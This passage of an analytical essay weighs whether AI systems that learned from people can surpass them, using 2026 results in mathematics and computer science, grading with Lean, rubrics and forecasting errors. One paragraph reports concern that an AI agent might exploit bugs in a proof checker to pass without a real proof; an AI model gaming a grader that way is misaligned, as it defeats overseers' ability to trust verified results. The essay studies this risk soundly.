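Byrnes doubts that language models could close this loop by themselves. When a critic cited a new mathematics system as evidence that they could, Byrnes objected that it relied on the proof checker Lean, whereas people made progress in mathematics long before such software existed. His objection is a reason to doubt that models can close the loop without a grader such as Lean, but a system that began by copying people can still use one.

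## What the teacher picture predicts about progress past human level, and what happened

By December 2026, AI systems had solved many mathematical problems that no person had solved. We can therefore compare the three views as forecasts of what happens when AI reaches human level.

| Forecast | What it expects | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Models that copy people level off near human ability unless developers change the method | A model trained only to imitate people keeps finding correct answers that nobody knew |
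| Modest lead | Models do somewhat better than any one person by combining what different people know | Models never beat the best person, or they regularly produce ideas that appear in nobody's writing |
| Continued progress with a grader | Models keep improving where something can score their attempts, and improve more slowly elsewhere | Progress stalls in mathematics or programming despite more practice, or is just as fast on tasks that nobody can score |

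The leading models' successes can refute the simple belief that AI has to level off near human ability because it started by learning from people. But these models also train with graders, so the forecast that imitation alone will plateau could still be true.

Unsolved problems in mathematics and computer science are a good test because no teacher could have supplied the answer, though people may still have taught the model the methods and concepts it needed. The three results below differ in how much people contributed and in who or what checked the work.

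### A faster algorithm for a logic problem

The task in the 3-SAT problem is to determine whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition gives three options, such as "A is true, B is false or C is true", and at least one of them has to hold. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found algorithms that reduced the 2 to about 1.3, but each extra variable still multiplied the time by a fixed factor. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Cook explained in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), was the claim that the worst-case time must be exponential.

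Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables, n. On large enough problems, it is faster than any algorithm whose running time is multiplied by a fixed factor above 1 with each added variable. An unreleased Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input, writing 14 million tokens in the process, roughly as much text as a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The result also has a version written for the proof checker Lean.

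A model at OpenAI independently found a similar result at about the same time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the one in the paper. He also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The discovery will therefore not make any real program faster.

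People supplied the question and a large body of earlier research. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, on subjects ranging from satisfiability to the octonions, a system of eight-dimensional numbers, but the list doesn't show which of them the model relied on to find the algorithm. The earlier research was also misleading in one respect, because many published results assumed the hypothesis was true. A model that gave the most common expert opinion would have called it probably true. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of learning the answer.

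### The cheapest way to connect a network

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable between two cities. In general, an algorithm has to look at every possible link, so it can't do better than linear time, in which doubling the number of links doubles the running time. In the 1990s, researchers found a linear-time algorithm that makes random choices, and they later came extremely close to linear time without randomness. On November 23, Song (2026) achieved linear time without randomness in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, a paper with Sanjeev Khanna and Aaron Putterman.

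In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) passed on the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work. These experts could therefore recognize a correct algorithm that their field had failed to find for decades. Cunningham's point that people can often judge work they could not produce seems to apply even to research at this level.

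### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Knowing where the zeros are helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described asking Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but an unreleased version improved a longstanding result about how many of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof he had produced with Claude.

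Alpöge supplied much of the direction. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes combining two different ideas in a simplified setting and then guiding the work to the matching setting for the real problem. He says Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

His example of Claude's contribution concerns an older argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used to settle a related problem. The argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function reaches zero at the same point, and it is hard to find an equivalent in the whole numbers. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to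 astonish other mathematicians.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because it needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. This is plausible for the Riemann hypothesis but not true of AI discoveries in general, as the algorithm for 3-SAT shows. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a report that contrasts Alpöge's method with hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

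Alpöge published no readable paper, since the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the code within a day:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics.
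2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers accepted every step. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The last precaution was new. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, including some in the core of Lean, so people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the two verified checkers, had not seen an agent try this without being told to. But any flaw in a grader becomes more dangerous as the student becomes more capable, and even proof checkers, which are among the most reliable graders, can have flaws.

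### New ideas or new combinations

The modest-lead forecast allows models to combine what people know, and some of the results of 2026 fit that description. In May, OpenAI's model refuted the conjecture by Erdős using known tools in an area where nobody seems to have applied them. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, as saying that the model did not invent anything fundamentally new. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. If she is right, the model's advantage was that it did not act on a mistake its teachers shared, which a vote among them would have preserved.

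Other results look less like combinations. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, a post from the following day, Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years. She said the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code" built by a strange recursive construction. This was a first impression, and she thought a more natural proof might exist. But if the construction is new, it is the kind of idea that models should not regularly produce under the modest-lead forecast.

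The Riemann proof is harder to classify. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said such problems probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports his remark and adds that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet what new ideas it offers. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. No individual knows all of that well, so breadth of knowledge alone may have been a large advantage.

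Any proof consists of small steps that follow accepted rules, so there is no sharp line between a new idea and a very long combination of old ones. The forecast's word "modest" is harder to defend. The highest bar on Cunningham's scale is matching the best person on every question, and these systems answered questions that the best people had failed to answer for decades, even if all the ideas they combined came from human writing.

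The results do not show how often such attempts succeed, because companies have more reason to announce a proof than a failure. Anthropic's August post is unusual in describing a failed attempt. Aaronson puts the number of results in the October release at 372, Torres at 377 and Williams at 706.

### Tasks that are hard to score

All these successes came in fields where a proof can settle whether an answer is right. The forecast of continued progress also implies that AI should improve more slowly where nothing can settle this. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that this is happening. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

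OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, part of the October release, came with a Lean certificate, but Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without help from AI. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it relied on earlier work without explaining how the proof got around known obstacles. Lean checks whether a proof is correct but not whether it is clear, so training with Lean as the only grader does not reward clear writing. Alpöge's 250,000 pages have the same problem.

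However, when Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra to state two properties of one part of the proof, it gave a reasonable answer by combining claims from throughout the paper. An AI system can therefore sometimes explain another AI system's badly written work, which is an open-ended task. The paper's poor writing may reflect what the model's developers asked for more than what the model could do.

An apparent gap can also come from errors in the test or its grading. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed six tests on which leading models seemed to struggle. Most of the supposedly wrong answers that they examined were due to a grading mistake, an incorrect official solution or an unclear question. The table gives the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol over four attempts per question.

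| Test | Original score | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% |

The corrected scores leave out questions that the physicists could not repair, so each pair of scores covers slightly different questions. Still, faulty grading evidently hid a large part of the model's ability, even on questions with definite answers. Scores on open-ended work could be further off in either direction, since a judge may also reward an answer that merely sounds good.

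To make open-ended tasks easier to score, AI laboratories pay doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write the tasks along with rubrics, which break a good answer into points a judge can check. This fits the forecast that progress will continue where there is a grader, because developers are building graders where none existed. It also suggests that models cannot yet be trusted to decide what counts as good professional work. But a model can learn to score higher on a rubric than the person who wrote it.

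Rubrics leave things out, though. Suppose one covers 60% of what makes a legal memo good. Training raises a model's score on that part from 50% to 95%, while its score on the rest stays at 50%. The rubric score rises by 45 points, but the memo's overall quality rises by only 27, from 50% to 77%.

Observers disagree about how far the success in mathematics will extend. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Williams thinks the skill might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could prove the hardest theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because a plan for a wedding can't be definitely tested in advance. The evidence that AI is better at testable tasks than at open-ended ones is stronger than the evidence that this gap is growing.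 To show that it is growing, researchers would need a measure of open-ended work that stayed reliable from year to year.

### The pace, and what forecasters expected

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When the research organization Epoch AI released it in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. By September 2026, the best models solved 94%, according to Benjamin Todd (2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Mathematicians wrote the problems and already knew the answers, so the rise shows how quickly models improved within the range of what people know. Even a perfect score would not show that a model had gone beyond that range.

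Progress on unsolved problems was then fast as well. Exactly six months passed between OpenAI's announcement about the Erdős conjecture and Alpöge's proof. Aaronson reports that on November 23 Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and that OpenAI released its own later the same day. The two companies had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis at almost the same time. This timing suggests that the models had improved in general and that the results did not depend on one lucky insight.

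Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that almost everyone had predicted too little progress. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026.

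Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis were further off. Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, Williams reports, and superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. The forecasting site Metaculus had an expected date in the 2040s as recently as July and around 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz points out that many users do not update their forecasts continuously, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls being asked at a dinner the night before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

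The belief that a student cannot pass its teacher might explain some of these errors, but a simpler explanation is that people underestimated the speed of progress in general. If the belief were the main cause, forecasters should have done badly only on questions about surpassing people. They did badly on other questions too. A ceiling at human level would not have kept models from solving FrontierMath, because people had solved all of it. Nor does the belief explain why superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, when by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July.

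Tao's remark in March comes closest to the teacher picture, since it implies that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require something not yet in the literature. But a person can believe that and still expect AI to find what is missing eventually. Without the forecasters' reasons, we can't tell how many of them assumed a ceiling on AI progress.

Claude made the same mistake as the people it learned from. In an answer that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude gave an effort like Alpöge's a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. This is only one answer, but it is what we would expect from a model that had copied expert opinion on a question whose answer couldn't be checked quickly.

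### Why passing people says little about speed

A training method does not change when a model reaches human level. AlphaGo Zero, for example, used the same algorithm before and after it passed the best human Go players. Human level matters more for a model that learns by copying people, because it then runs out of better examples to copy. Ord's forecast of a slowdown near the top of the human range rests on this. Beyond that point, the speed of progress depends on the other things that drive improvement, which can be plentiful or scarce.

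One of them is computing power. The Next Web reported that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents over 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down. According to Quanta Magazine, the company's mathematicians directed the agents and Lean checked the proof. If all the agents ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years. With a hundredth of the computing power, the same agents would have needed about a year. Progress would have looked much slower, even though the result would have been just as far beyond human level.

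Slow grading also limits how fast a model can improve. Volunteers took a day to verify the Riemann proof, but a new treatment for a slowly progressing disease may need years of trials. A model that has to wait a year for each result gets ten rounds of feedback in a decade, no matter how capable it is.

The greatest uncertainty is how much AI speeds up research on AI itself. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not accelerated significantly. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

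AI can write most of the code without speeding up research very much. Suppose a project spends 40% of its time on writing code, 40% on running experiments and 20% on deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the project takes 4 + 40 + 20 = 64% as long as before, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only to about 1.7. A much larger gain would require AI to choose better experiments or make them quicker to run.

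On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The two statements may not conflict, because AI could contribute a great deal while progress stays steady if each further improvement is also harder to find. More frequent releases also do not necessarily mean that ability is growing faster, because a company can divide the same progress into smaller steps. The October report deserves more weight on speed because it rests on measurements, but it covers only one company and a period that ended before most of the autumn's discoveries appeared.
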